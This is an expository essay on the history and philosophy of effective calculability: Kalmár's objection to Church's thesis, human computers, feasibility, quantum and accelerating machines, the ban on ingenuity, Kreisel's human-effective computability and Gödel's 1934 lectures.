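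Of the four conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the procedure clearly meets only the requirement of pencil and paper. The instruction "Try to prove by any correct means that the machine never halts" is not exact, because it doesn't tell the clerk what to write next. Kalmár himself admitted that mathematicians use the idea of a correct proof without an exact definition. Following the instruction also takes ingenuity. A clerk who never thought of multiples of 3 would not find the proof in the example, and would be no more at fault than one who was told to look for a clever proof in first-order logic and didn't find it. And we don't know that the procedure always ends. It does only if every true statement of the form "machine *n* never halts" has a proof that somebody could find.

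We could make the instructions exact by choosing one formal system whose theorems are all true and telling the clerk to search through its proofs. The work would then take no ingenuity, but the procedure would certainly fail to give a result for some *n*, since otherwise it would solve the halting problem.

Kalmár considered using a different formal system for each *n*. If machine *n* never halts, some consistent system can prove this, because we can add the fact to basic arithmetic as a new axiom. But he saw that this gains very little, because to know that the new system is consistent, we must already have shown that the machine never halts. Adding all the true axioms at once would not help either. There are infinitely many, and no finite list of instructions generates exactly those, so we would be giving the clerk something like the infinite book of answers.

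Kalmár also foresaw the complaint that his procedure is not uniform, since different machines may need quite different proofs. He answered that uniformity is relative. A schoolchild thinks each arithmetic problem has its own method, and later learns that one method for linear equations covers them all. Group theory similarly unified methods that had seemed to belong separately to algebra, number theory and geometry. He therefore wanted to leave uniformity out of the definition of a calculable function.

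The examples are good, but they don't support that proposal. The schoolchild's methods turned out to be uniform because someone found finite instructions that cover all the cases, and Kalmár had no such instructions for *h*. An effective method has to be one set of instructions for all arguments, even if nobody knows which set it is. Otherwise every function would be calculable, because for any function and any single argument, some instruction such as "write 5" gives the right value.

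The challenge to name a failing *n* also does not count against Church's thesis. Kalmár is right that nobody can meet it, but nobody could meet it even if the procedure sometimes never ended, because a proof that it fails for some *n* would supply the very proof it was looking for. A defender of the thesis doesn't have to believe that such an *n* exists. Perhaps for every machine that never halts, some mathematician could eventually prove that it never halts. The thesis implies only that no single rote method would find all these proofs.

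Kalmár ended by suggesting that logicians call such families of problems unsolvable by general recursive procedures, rather than simply unsolvable. Unsolvability by general recursive procedures is all that the mathematics proves without Church's thesis.

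## Execution by a person with pencil and paper

The third condition on the modern list is that a human being can do the work using only pencil and paper. In 1936, many thousands of people did this for a living. They worked as computers in businesses, government offices and research establishments, carrying out long calculations by fixed rules.

### Human computers

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous new set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables for the revolutionary government. He borrowed the division of labour from Adam Smith and set out to manufacture logarithms the way a factory makes pins. *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* describes three groups of workers. The first was four or five mathematicians who did the analysis and calculated some fundamental numbers, the second was seven or eight calculators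 who also knew analysis, and the third only added and subtracted. *The Tables du Cadastre*, a history on the website of the Indian institute INCOIS, puts the third group at 60 to 80 people, while History of Information's *de Prony Produces Mathematical Tables Calculated by Hairdressers* puts it at about ninety. Many of these workers were hairdressers who had lost their work in the Revolution.

Addition was enough because de Prony used the method of differences. Here it is for a table of cubes, where each row below the cubes gives the differences between neighbouring entries in the row above:

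| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Cube | 0 | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 |
| First difference | | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 |
| Second difference | | | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Third difference | | | | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The third difference of the cubes is always 6. To find the next cube, the computer adds 6 to 24 to get 30, adds 30 to 61 to get 91, and adds 91 to 125 to get 216. Each new cube takes three additions, and the person doing them does not need to know what a cube is. Logarithms have no constant differences, but treating them as if they did introduces very little error over a short stretch. The mathematicians therefore had to supply new starting numbers at intervals.

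The same arrangement was in use when Turing was writing. The Mathematical Tables Project began in New York in 1938 as a relief programme for the unemployed. By 1940 it had 450 staff and was the largest computing organization in the world, according to NIST, the American standards institute. It produced 37 volumes of tables. MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed* explains that Gertrude Blanch, who led the work, had to put the calculations in a form that people with little mathematical training could handle.

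Turing described electronic computers by comparing them with people calculating with pencil and paper. In his 1945 design for the ACE, an early electronic computer, he wrote that it would solve some of the problems that can be solved "by human clerical labour, working to fixed rules, and without understanding". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he specified which problems by stating how much paper and time the clerk would have. In 1948 he wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who is "subject to strict discipline" is "in effect a universal machine", meaning a Turing machine that can simulate any other.

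### What the definition ignores

The clerk in the definition of an effective method never gets tired or bored, makes a mistake, dies or runs out of paper. Turing's human computer can stop after every step, because pauses between steps do not change the result. Gurevich remarks that Rogers did not emphasize enough that resources are unlimited.

Each calculation must still end after finitely many steps, so it uses only finitely many sheets of paper. The clerk is otherwise an ordinary person, who can take in only a limited amount of information at once and does one thing at a time.

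The clerk's tools are limited too. Gurevich stresses that what counts as effective depends on the tools, and that ruler and compass differ from pen and paper. Someone with a ruler and compass can draw the diagonal of a unit square in one step, and its length is exactly √2. The clerk can write down as many decimal places of √2 as anyone wants, but never all of them.

The difference between this clerk and a real one can be huge. A truth table for a formula with 30 letters has 1,073,741,824 rows. A real clerk who wrote one row a second, with no breaks, would need about 34 years to finish it.

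Paper is less of a problem here. At 50 rows to a sheet, the table for 30 letters would fill about 21 million sheets, but a clerk can erase each row before starting the next and stop at the first F. A calculation that needs a lot of paper also always needs a lot of time, because filling each new square takes a step.

### Why memory and perception stay limited

We ignore the limits on time and paper but keep the limits on memory and perception, partly because paper already makes up for a small memory. A person who can't remember a 50-digit number can write it down and come back to it, so a larger memory would save time but would not make any new function calculable.

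An infinite memory would make every function calculable. Suppose the clerk could be in infinitely many different states of mind, and let *f* be any function of natural numbers whose values are all 0 or 1. Given a row of *n* strokes, the clerk enters a new state at each stroke and so finishes in state number *n*, where the rule is to write *f*(*n*). Each step is simple, but the rules for all the states together are the infinite book of answers again, this time stored in the clerk's head. Infinitely many distinguishable symbols would have the same effect, since each question could be a single symbol with its own rule. Byrnes and Sieg report in *An abstract model for parallel computations* that Turing regarded the limits of human memory as the ultimate reason for the restrictions in his analysis.

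Removing the limits on time and paper does no such damage, because each step remains as simple as before. It also makes negative results stronger. If a clerk with unlimited time has no method for deciding first-order logic, then a clerk who works for forty years has none either. A fixed limit would make the definition useless, because someone who can take only a million steps can read at most a fixed amount of the input, and a finite table could list the answers for everything they could read.

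### Feasible calculation

Paul Bernays pointed out in 1935 that an expression such as 67^(257^729) has no concrete meaning for actual human calculation. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) discusses what a more realistic notion of computability would look like, and uses "feasibilism" for the view that what matters is what one can do within acceptable limits.

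One proposal is to allow only numbers that a person could actually reach. Alexander Yessenin-Volpin built a philosophy of mathematics on such "feasible numbers", but Michael Dummett objected that the idea leads to a false conclusion. Anyone can count to 1, and a person who can count to *n* can surely count to *n* + 1, so anyone can count to 67^(257^729). Choosing a largest feasible number would stop the argument, but any choice would be arbitrary.

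Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds avoided this difficulty in 1965 by looking at how the work grows with the length of the input. On the view now named after them, a problem is feasible if some method solves it in a *polynomial* number of steps, which means at most a constant times *nᵏ* steps for inputs of length *n* and some fixed *k*. Long multiplication meets this standard because multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes *n*² products of single digits, plus some adding and carrying. Doubling the length therefore makes the work about four times as long. The truth-table test is not polynomial, because each additional letter doubles the number of rows. It is still unknown whether some other method tests every propositional formula in a polynomial number of steps, a question equivalent to the P versus NP problem.

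Ladha and colleagues give several reasons to draw the line here:

- Doing one polynomial method after another is still polynomial, and so is using one as a step within another. A limit of *n*² steps would not have this property.
- The line does not depend much on the clerk's equipment. A Turing machine with one tape needs about *n*² steps to check whether a string of *n* symbols reads the same backwards, and a machine with two tapes needs only about *n*, but both are polynomial.
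- Polynomial methods with very high powers are rare in practice, and mathematicians tend to improve the ones they find. For factoring polynomials, they reduced the number of steps from about *n*⁸ in 1982 to about *n*³.

The third reason is only a partial answer to an obvious objection. A method that takes *n*¹⁰ steps is polynomial, yet for *n* = 30 it needs more than 500,000 times as many steps as the truth table has rows. The Cobham-Edmonds notion concerns how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the input, and is a poor guide to whether a person could finish a particular calculation.

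Ladha and colleagues repeat Turing's analysis of the human computer for a clerk who has only a feasible amount of paper and can take only a feasible number of steps. They arrive at a Turing machine with a feasible time limit, but the argument doesn't show that this limit must be polynomial.

Ladha and colleagues think there is a deeper reason for this failure. Giving the clerk a coin to toss does not make any new functions calculable, but nobody has proved whether it lets the clerk solve more problems in polynomial time. They argue that a convincing derivation of polynomial time for the clerk without a coin would carry over to the clerk with one, and would have to settle whether the two clerks can solve the same problems in polynomial time. This is a famous open question in mathematics, and one should not expect a philosophical argument to answer it.

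The last step seems too strong. We could correctly describe what each clerk can do without knowing whether the two descriptions cover the same problems. But Ladha and colleagues are right that feasibility has no counterpart to Turing's analysis, perhaps for the simpler reason that "not too many", unlike "finitely many", isn't exact before anyone analyses it.

### Quantum methods

Some ways of computing include steps that a person can't take, however much time they have. In *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods*, Sprevak (2022) argues that certain quantum algorithms are computational methods but not effective ones.

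David Deutsch's algorithm is the simplest example. A function *f* has the value 0 or 1 for each of the arguments 0 and 1, and we want to know whether *f*(0) = *f*(1). A clerk has to look up both values. A quantum computer needs to use the device that calculates *f* only once:

1. Put a quantum bit into an equal superposition of 0 and 1.
2. Apply the device. It reverses the sign of the part for 0 if *f*(0) is 1, and of the part for 1 if *f*(1) is 1.
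3. Recombine the two parts. If *f*(0) = *f*(1), the part for 1 cancels out and a measurement gives 0. Otherwise the part for 0 cancels out and a measurement gives 1.

A clerk can work out the result on paper. Let *a* be 1 if *f*(0) is 0 and −1 if *f*(0) is 1, and define *b* from *f*(1) in the same way. After step 3, the part for 0 has the size (*a* + *b*)/2 and the part for 1 has the size (*a* − *b*)/2. If *f*(0) = 0 and *f*(1) = 1, these are 0 and 1, so the measurement gives 1. But to write down *a* and *b*, the clerk had to look up both values of *f*. For larger quantum computers, the written calculation soon becomes unmanageable. The state of 30 quantum bits generally takes 1,073,741,824 numbers to describe, which is also the number of rows in the truth table for 30 letters.

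Sprevak argues that an idealised human cannot carry out steps like these, or at least not at will. Jack Copeland, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, and Richard Sylvan made a similar point in 1999. One might reply that the clerk who does the arithmetic is following the same method in a different medium. Sprevak answers that two methods are different if their worst-case demands on time or memory grow differently, even if they always give the same results. We already distinguish ways of sorting a list on this basis. Some quantum methods have worst-case demands unlike those of any known effective method, so he concludes that these quantum methods are not effective.

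The word "known" leaves open the possibility that someone will find an effective method that does equally well. *Efficient classical simulation of the Deutsch-Jozsa* (2015) describes an efficient simulation, without quantum mechanics, of the extension of Deutsch's algorithm to longer inputs, and concludes that the quantum algorithm offers no speed-up over it. Searching an unsorted list is a better example for Sprevak. Lov Grover's quantum algorithm needs roughly 1,000 look-ups to find an entry in a list of a million, while a clerk who checks one entry at a time may need almost a million.

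Quantum computers do not threaten the Church-Turing thesis, which is about which functions can be computed. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* notes that their advantage lies in efficiency, not in what they can compute. A person with enough time and paper can calculate every value a quantum computer produces.

### Thesis M

Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, was perhaps the first to clearly separate the Church-Turing thesis from the question of whether a machine could produce values that no person could ever calculate. In 1980 he formulated Thesis M, which states that a Turing machine can compute whatever a machine can calculate. Copeland and Shagrir note in *Physical Computation* that he immediately narrowed the thesis to deterministic, discrete mechanical devices, which work in separate steps without randomness.

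Such a device can still do many things at once, unlike the clerk. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is either alive or dead, and all the cells update at the same moment. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and the states of its eight neighbours. A clerk can instead write the new grid on a second sheet, one cell at a time.

Gandy wanted to show that this kind of copying always works. He laid down four principles, roughly as follows:

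- A finite description, built up from labels for the machine's parts, captures each state of the machine.
- There is a limit on how many levels of parts within parts the machine can have.
- A limited number of kinds of basic part make up the machine, and they determine in only one way how it fits together.
- What happens in a small region depends only on the region's immediate surroundings. Gandy called this the principle of local causation.

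He proved that a Turing machine can compute whatever a device satisfying these principles calculates. The principles restrict machines much as the limits on memory and perception restrict people. Without local causation, for example, the next move of one part could depend on the arrangement of the entire machine. If there were infinitely many possible arrangements, the machine's rule could be another infinite table of answers.

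Gandy based the principles on the physical assumptions that parts can't be arbitrarily small and that signals can't travel arbitrarily fast. Szabó contrasts this with Turing, who started from the limits of human cognition.

It is unclear whether every discrete deterministic machine satisfies Gandy's principles, though the theorem itself is not in doubt. Gandy pointed out that Thesis M fails for some machines in Newtonian physics, where rigid rods can have any length and messengers can travel at any speed. He also excluded analogue machines, which work with continuous quantities. István Németi and his colleagues have described a computer that exploits the slowing of time by gravity. It could run a search forever by its own clock while only a finite time passes for an observer, who receives a signal if the search succeeds. If no signal arrives by a certain moment, the observer knows that the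 search never succeeds. They say this is consistent with accepted science and that people might even build such a computer one day. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats it as a counterexample to Gandy's claim that all discrete deterministic devices satisfy his principles, but regards what real machines can do as an open question.

### Accelerating machines

An *accelerating Turing machine* is a hypothetical machine that goes beyond ordinary Turing machines without relying on relativity. It takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, it completes infinitely many steps in two moments. Hermann Weyl discussed the idea in 1927.

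To find out whether Turing machine *n* halts, the accelerating machine does the following:

1. Write 0 on a square reserved for the answer.
2. Copy the steps of machine *n*, one by one.
3. If machine *n* halts, change the 0 to 1.

After two moments we look at the square. It contains 1 if machine *n* halted, and still contains 0 if machine *n* runs forever.

The instructions are finite and exact, and a clerk could start following them. But the clerk can never get a "no" from them, because the 0 counts as an answer only after infinitely many steps. An effective method must finish in finitely many steps, and completing infinitely many steps in a finite time does not meet that requirement. Copeland therefore holds that accelerating machines do not count against the Church-Turing thesis. He uses them instead against what he calls the maximality thesis, the claim that every function a machine can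 generate is effectively calculable. The example shows that this claim is false if "machine" includes machines that the laws of physics rule out.

Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, doubts that the accelerating machine gives an answer. He starts from a puzzle that James Thomson published in 1954, in which someone switches a lamp on and off infinitely many times, faster and faster, within a finite time. Is the lamp on or off afterwards? Thomson thought that neither was possible. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that the description doesn't determine the lamp's final state, because it covers only the times before the end. Müller argues that the same is true of the answer square, because the description specifies only what is on the square after each step, and there is no last step.

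If we add the rule that the square changes only when the machine changes it, a machine that Müller describes leads to a contradiction. It writes the digits of π one after another on a single square, each replacing the one before. When it has finished, the square must contain a digit, which would have to be the last digit of π, but π has no last digit. Müller concludes that an accelerating machine either has no output or leads to a contradiction.

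This argument works against the π machine but not clearly against the halting machine. Suppose we add only a weaker rule, that if a square has kept the same symbol from some moment before the end, it still has that symbol at the end. The halting machine's answer square changes at most once after the 0 appears, so the rule determines what is on it at the end. The rule doesn't apply to the π machine's square, which never stops changing, so it leads to no contradiction. Müller considers whether machines like the halting machine might escape his dilemma, and objects that a 0 can count as output only if it is the effect of all infinitely many steps. But the first step put the 0 there, and it remains because no later step removed it. That seems enough for the 0 to count as the output of an imaginary machine. It gives no reason to think that anyone could build one, and Müller's main conclusion is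 that such machines are impossible in the actual world.

### Whether the thesis concerns only people

Müller's broader aim is to refute Copeland's claim that the Church-Turing thesis is about human calculation and implies nothing about the limits of machines. Müller argues that the thesis covers all step-by-step digital computation, whether a person or a machine does it.

Copeland relies on the vocabulary of the 1930s, when a computer was a person, and on the problem that Church and Turing wanted to solve. That problem, the Entscheidungsproblem, was to find a method that people could use. Turing introduced his machines by comparing them with a man computing a number. Church, reviewing Turing's paper in 1937, wrote that one can regard "a human calculator, provided with pencil and paper and explicit instructions" as a kind of Turing machine.

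Copeland adds that the usual evidence for the thesis does not extend to machines. The definitions that Church, Turing and others proposed all cover the same functions, which is strong evidence for a claim about effective methods. But they were all attempts to define effective methods, so their agreement is little evidence about what a physical device might do. Shagrir, in *Effective Computation by Human and Machine*, describes the dominant view as the one on which effective computation means computation by a human.

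Müller grants that "computer" meant a person, but points out that calculating machines had existed for centuries and that Turing knew this perfectly well. He has three main arguments:

- At the start of his 1936 paper, Turing calls a number computable if a machine can write down its decimal. In a lecture in 1947, Turing said that "rule of thumb" processes and "machine processes" were synonymous. Müller thinks that what mattered to Turing was the mechanical character of the process, not who carries it out.
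- It would be odd if the Entscheidungsproblem were unsolvable for people but not for machines.
- The maximality thesis is a straw man. It does not mention algorithms, so analogue devices might refute it, and nobody who holds the traditional view needs to defend it.

The quotations support Müller less than they appear to. In the same 1947 lecture, Turing explained that by "machine process" he meant one that the type of machine in his 1936 paper could carry out. His remark therefore means that rule-of-thumb processes are the ones Turing machines can carry out, which is the Church-Turing thesis and its converse. Müller could have found better support in Church's 1937 review, which describes Turing's proposal in terms of any computing machine of finite size with parts of finite size. But Turing had not imposed those conditions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia there is no evidence that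 either man held a view about the limits of physical machines in general.

It would not be so odd for a machine to succeed where people have no method. If Németi's computer existed, it could determine whether any given first-order formula is valid by searching for a proof and signalling if it found one. But Hilbert's circle had asked for a method that a person with pencil and paper could follow by rote, and we would still not have one.

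Müller's complaint about the straw man is fair. His version of the thesis covers only procedures that go "step by step" according to an algorithm, and for ordinary procedures of this kind it makes no difference whether a person or a machine does the work. The two readings differ only for a machine that completes infinitely many steps or takes steps that no person can copy on paper. Turing's analysis of the clerk supports neither reading for such a machine, so a defender of the wider reading has to rely on physics, as Gandy did.

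## Working without insight or ingenuity

The fourth condition on the modern list is that following the instructions must take no insight, intuition or ingenuity. Without this condition, a person with unlimited time and paper might solve problems by having good ideas.

### One integral, two ways

People can do some calculus tasks with or without insight. Differentiating a formula gives another formula, for the rate at which the first one changes. Integrating reverses this.

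Differentiation takes no ingenuity, because there is a rule for each way of building a formula out of shorter ones. For example, the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. The clerk finds the last operation used in building the formula, applies its rule, and then does the same with the shorter formulas that remain. The formulas keep getting shorter, so the work ends. For *x* − ln(1 + *eˣ*), the rules give 1 − *eˣ*/(1 + *eˣ*), which equals 1/(1 + *eˣ*).

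Suppose we want to integrate 1/(1 + *eˣ*). No general rule gives the integral of a fraction from the integrals of its top and bottom. Someone with experience might notice that multiplying the top and bottom by *e⁻ˣ* gives *e⁻ˣ*/(1 + *e⁻ˣ*), where the top is minus the derivative of the bottom. The integral is therefore minus the logarithm of the bottom, −ln(1 + *e⁻ˣ*). This is quick, but a clerk told to "rewrite the fraction in a helpful way" would not know what to write.

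The clerk can follow these steps instead:

1. Write *t* for *eˣ* and divide by *t*. This gives 1/(*t*(1 + *t*)).
2. Split the result into simple fractions: 1/*t* − 1/(1 + *t*).
3. Look up the integral of each: ln *t* − ln(1 + *t*).
4. Put *eˣ* back in place of *t*: *x* − ln(1 + *eˣ*).

The two answers look different but are the same function. Somebody once had to think of the substitution in step 1, but it works for every quotient of polynomials in *eˣ*, so the clerk doesn't have to think of it. In 1969 Robert Risch described a method for a much larger class of functions, which also shows when no formula of the usual kind exists. The clerk can follow it by rote as long as the clerk can tell whether any constant that comes up is zero.

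### What the clerk must be able to do

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1938) described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. We use intuition to make spontaneous judgements that do not result from conscious reasoning, such as that every whole number splits into primes in only one way. We use ingenuity to arrange propositions or diagrams so that nobody can seriously doubt the intuitive steps. The rules of a formal system usually allow many next lines, and choosing a useful one takes ingenuity.

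A clerk who searches through all possible proofs doesn't have to choose which to try, so in Turing's words "ingenuity is replaced by patience". Intuition is harder to replace. Turing recalled that some people had hoped to replace all the intuitive judgements of mathematics with finitely many rules, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem ended this hope.

An effective method may not rely on insight or ingenuity. Its instructions can't require the clerk to find a proof, pick a promising substitution, or judge how plausible a statement is. Someone who has checked millions of even numbers may reasonably believe Goldbach's conjecture, but this belief doesn't give the clerk a rule for writing "true".

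A clerk working without insight or ingenuity must still be able to find the next instruction and copy signs correctly. The clerk must also be able to name things by signs and "recognize them again", an assumption of Hilbert's that Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) quote in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*.

Juliet Floyd points out in *“Surveyability” in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing* (2023) that people cannot tell ten strokes from eleven at a glance, and can easily recognize the number of objects this way only up to about four. An instruction such as "if the two rows have the same number of strokes, write 1" therefore has to be split into smaller steps. The clerk can cross off one stroke from each row in turn and see whether both rows run out together.

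Even the smallest steps require something like what Turing called intuition. Recognising a mark as a 7 is a spontaneous judgement, made without conscious reasoning. If the condition banned all such judgements, nobody could follow any instructions, so it must mean something narrower, perhaps that the clerk makes only judgements that every trained person would make immediately and in the same way. Floyd quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that people "don't come to blows" over whether someone has followed a rule. They do disagree about which conjectures are plausible and which substitutions are promising, so a test based on agreement seems to classify these cases correctly.

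### Whether exactness is enough

Jack Copeland writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the informal definition lacks rigour because it leaves a key requirement, that the method demand no insight or ingenuity, "unexplicated". One could argue that the requirement needs no explanation because it is redundant, since instructions that determine every step seem to leave no room for ingenuity. Rosser's 1939 definition does not mention ingenuity. It requires only that every step be precisely determined in advance and that the method be certain to produce the answer in finitely many steps.

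Salmon also runs the two ideas together. He calls a procedure automatic, or deterministic, if it never calls for or permits initiative or creative choice. But he separates this from being infallible, which means never giving a wrong value. A procedure can have both properties and still not be effective, because it may never give any value at all. Here are some procedures that the three requirements separate:

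| Procedure | Automatic | Never gives a wrong answer | Always gives an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-table test for tautologies | yes | yes | yes |
| Writing "no" for every formula, as a test for tautologies | yes | no | yes |
| Searching for a proof, as a test for validity in first-order logic | yes | yes | no |
| Asking Enderton's brilliant mathematician whether a sentence of arithmetic is true | no | yes | yes |

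Only the last procedure fails because of how someone gets the answer.

Instructions can determine every step and still include one that nobody can do by rote. Dershowitz and Gurevich start from three postulates: an algorithm goes through a sequence of states, each state is a mathematical structure, and a fixed, finite description governs every move from one state to the next. Suppose that a basic operation *D* correctly determines whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution in whole numbers. The program "apply *D* to the equation and copy the answer" is finite and exact, and it leaves no choices. It satisfies all three postulates, although Matiyasevich's theorem and the Church-Turing thesis together imply that no effective method does what *D* does. To exclude such "magical abilities", Dershowitz and Gurevich add a fourth postulate, which allows an algorithm to start only with "undeniably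 computable" operations.

In the definition of an effective method, exactness determines which step comes next, and the ban on ingenuity limits what a single step can be. Many writers probably use "exact" to mean also that each step is simple enough to do by rote. The ban is then redundant, but only because the meaning of "exact" already includes it.

Neither version lists the steps a clerk may take, but Post gave such a list in 1936. His "worker" faces a row of boxes and can only check whether the current box is marked, make or erase a mark in it, and move one box to the right or left. To add a stroke to a row of strokes, for example, the worker moves right to the first empty box and marks it. We can see that none of these acts requires ingenuity without defining the term. It is much less obvious that they are enough to carry out every effective method.

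### "Humans who calculate"

Wittgenstein discussed Turing's 1936 paper with Turing and their friend Alister Watson in the summer of 1937. He later wrote of Turing's machines, "These are humans who calculate". According to Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, Turing had modelled a step in a formal system on an ordinary human activity, reckoning by a rule without thinking about it. Wittgenstein had himself compared people to unthinking machines, for instance in his discussion of "reading machines", and Floyd does not read his remark as an attack. She thinks he was warning against the idea that a machine somehow already contains all its future movements, an idea that makes us forget what people do when they follow rules. Wittgenstein's biographer Ray Monk remains unconvinced and sees the two men as much more opposed.

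Wittgenstein added that one could express Turing's ideas as games, and that the interesting ones would lead the player to a nonsensical instruction. For example, the player might have to "go on in the same way" after getting into a circle, where they can no longer tell from these words what to do. The clerk who tried to calculate *d*(*k*) in the diagonal argument was in a similar position, because the instructions, though none required ingenuity, included starting the same task again.

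Someone who follows rules without understanding them may not be calculating. Peter Hacker argues in *Men, minds and machines* (1990) that many expressions apply literally or primarily only to human beings and creatures that behave like them, and he puts "calculate" in quotation marks when he applies it to electronic computers. Wittgenstein imagined an animal that walks over the keys of a calculating machine, itself formed by accident, and produces the correct product of two numbers. Most of us would hesitate to say that the animal had multiplied them.

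A clerk who uses Euclid's algorithm need not know what a common divisor is but, unlike the animal, must understand the instructions and try to follow them. The definition of an effective method depends on this, because under that definition the method is guaranteed to give the right result only if the person makes no slip. A slip is a failure to do what the instructions require, so the animal could not make one, because it was not following instructions. The fourth condition thus excludes insight into the problem but not understanding of the rules. Refusing to call the clerk's work "calculating" would not affect any of the results about effective methods, which concern only what a person can write down by following rules.

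### When a proof counts as a calculation

In 1972 the logician Georg Kreisel considered computability without the ban on ingenuity, which he called human-effective computability. Roughly, as Antonutti Marfori and Horsten explain in *Human-Effective Computability*, a total function *f* of natural numbers is human-effectively computable if, for every number *m*, someone can find a number *n* and prove that *f*(*m*) = *n*. The proof may use any correct means, as in Kalmár's procedure. The answer must be a standard numeral, since otherwise "*f*(*m*) = *f*(*m*)" would always be enough.

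The new notion depends on how we describe the function, so it is not simply a wider version of the old one. The function *c*, described earlier in terms of the continuum hypothesis, is effectively calculable. But proving that *c*(5) = 1 from this description would require proving the continuum hypothesis, which cannot be proved from the standard axioms.

Whether a Turing machine can compute every human-effectively computable function depends on what an idealised mathematician could prove. Kreisel thought that Turing's reasons for answering yes applied only to rote calculation, and he warned that any suitable idealisation would be far from ordinary experience. Antonutti Marfori and Horsten imagine a mathematical community that never makes mistakes or forgets anything, has no fixed limit on time or memory, and can keep discovering new axioms. But at any moment the community knows only finitely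 many axioms or general patterns for axioms, so a Turing machine could list everything that follows from what the community knows at that moment.

They compare two ways of making Kreisel's idea precise, one due to the logician John Myhill and the other to Stewart Shapiro:

- *Myhill's condition.* For every *m* there is an *n* such that the community can come to know that *f*(*m*) = *n*.
- *Shapiro's condition.* The community can come to know that Myhill's condition holds.

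Each condition has its own version of Church's thesis, according to which a Turing machine can compute any function that satisfies it.

Myhill's version is doubtful. Suppose the community lives forever and discovers a new axiom every year, and that these axioms together settle, for every *n*, whether Turing machine *n* halts. The community would eventually know each value of a function that no Turing machine computes, although it would know only finitely many axioms at any time. Antonutti Marfori and Horsten see no way to rule this out. The scenario is not a clear counterexample to Shapiro's version, because the community may never be able to prove that every case will be settled.

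### Sequences of theories

A community can also find new axioms systematically. If it accepts a theory *T*, it should also accept that whatever *T* proves is true. The *uniform reflection principle* expresses this for each formula *φ*: for every number *x*, if *T* proves *φ*(*x*), then *φ*(*x*). A consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove every instance of its own reflection principle, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible. Adding the principle for a starting theory *T*₀ to that theory therefore gives a stronger theory *T*₁, which has its own reflection principle, and repeating the step gives *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on. The community can then combine all these theories into *T*_ω, add its reflection principle, and continue. Turing studied sequences of this general kind in 1938, and Solomon Feferman developed the idea in 1962.

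The stages after the finite ones need names from which a clerk can work out the axioms. Many choices of names are possible, and each gives a different path through the possible theories.

Feferman proved that on some path the theories together prove every true sentence of arithmetic. If that path represents what mathematicians can know, they can know every value of any function definable in arithmetic, including functions that no Turing machine computes, and Myhill's version of Church's thesis is false. But Kreisel showed that the thesis is true on certain other paths, which have a stage for every ordinal that can be named in this way and a definition of the logical form called Π¹₁. If the theories on such a path settle a formula *φ*(*x*) for every number *x*, a Turing machine can settle it too. Kreisel had no convincing reason to exclude either kind of path, so he left the question open.

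Feferman's theorem does not give the clerk a way to discover every arithmetical truth, because no rote method can generate the path the theorem uses. A clerk who had such a method could also list all the truths of arithmetic. In Turing's version of such sequences, recognising that a formula names a stage is an intuitive step, equivalent to judging that some statement about numbers is true. Choosing the path therefore requires the intuition that the clerk has to do without.

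Shapiro's version of the thesis does much better. Antonutti Marfori and Horsten start with his system of Epistemic Arithmetic, which adds a symbol for "it is knowable that" to ordinary arithmetic. They then add reflection principles along any well-ordering that primitive recursive rules define, and count a statement as knowable if some theory in the sequence proves it. Their argument that the thesis holds in all these models runs as follows:

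1. Suppose that *f* satisfies Shapiro's condition. Then some single theory in the sequence proves that for every *m* there is an *n* such that *f*(*m*) = *n* is knowable.
2. Every theory in the sequence has the *numerical existence property*. This means that if it proves such a general statement, then for each particular *m* it also proves *f*(*m*) = *n* for some particular *n*.
3. The theory is a formal system, so a clerk can find *f*(*m*) by searching through its proofs. A Turing machine can therefore compute *f*.

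Under Myhill's condition the argument fails at step 1, because the values of *f* may come from later and later theories, with no single theory that proves them all.

Antonutti Marfori and Horsten conclude that Kreisel should have used Shapiro's condition, since the matching thesis is less sensitive to the choice of model. This stability comes largely from their assumption that the community's knowledge at any moment fits into a formal system. Someone who thinks a mathematician can grasp more than this at one time would not accept step 3. Under this assumption, it may still take a brilliant idea to prove that every value of *f* can be found, but once the community has that proof, a clerk needs only patience to find the values.

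## How effective calculability was defined from the informal notion

Kreisel allowed calculations to use any correct proof, but logicians in the mid-1930s considered only proofs in formal systems, whose rules a clerk can apply by rote. They asked which functions one can evaluate by such proofs. This let them go from "there is a method" to an exactly defined class of functions.

### Gödel's lectures in Princeton

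In the spring of 1934 Gödel lectured on his incompleteness theorem at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He wanted to state the theorem for formal systems in general, so he had to say what counts as one. He required a finite procedure for telling whether a formula is an axiom, and another for telling whether a formula follows from given formulas by one application of a rule.

The rule "from *A* and *A* → *B*, infer *B*" meets this requirement, because the clerk only has to compare the formulas symbol by symbol. The rule "write down any true sentence of arithmetic" does not meet it, and if Gödel had allowed that rule, his theorem would have been false, because a system with the rule proves every true sentence of arithmetic.

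For his proofs, Gödel replaced the still informal term "finite procedure" with the exact condition that the relations between code numbers corresponding to these checks be primitive recursive. He thought this was good enough in practice because the systems logicians used satisfied it.

Gödel remarked that a finite procedure yields each value of a primitive recursive function. In a footnote, he added that the converse "seems to be true" if one admits other kinds of recursion, such as recursion on two variables at once, which Ackermann's function uses. He said that nobody could prove this because finite computation had no definition, but that it served as a "heuristic principle".

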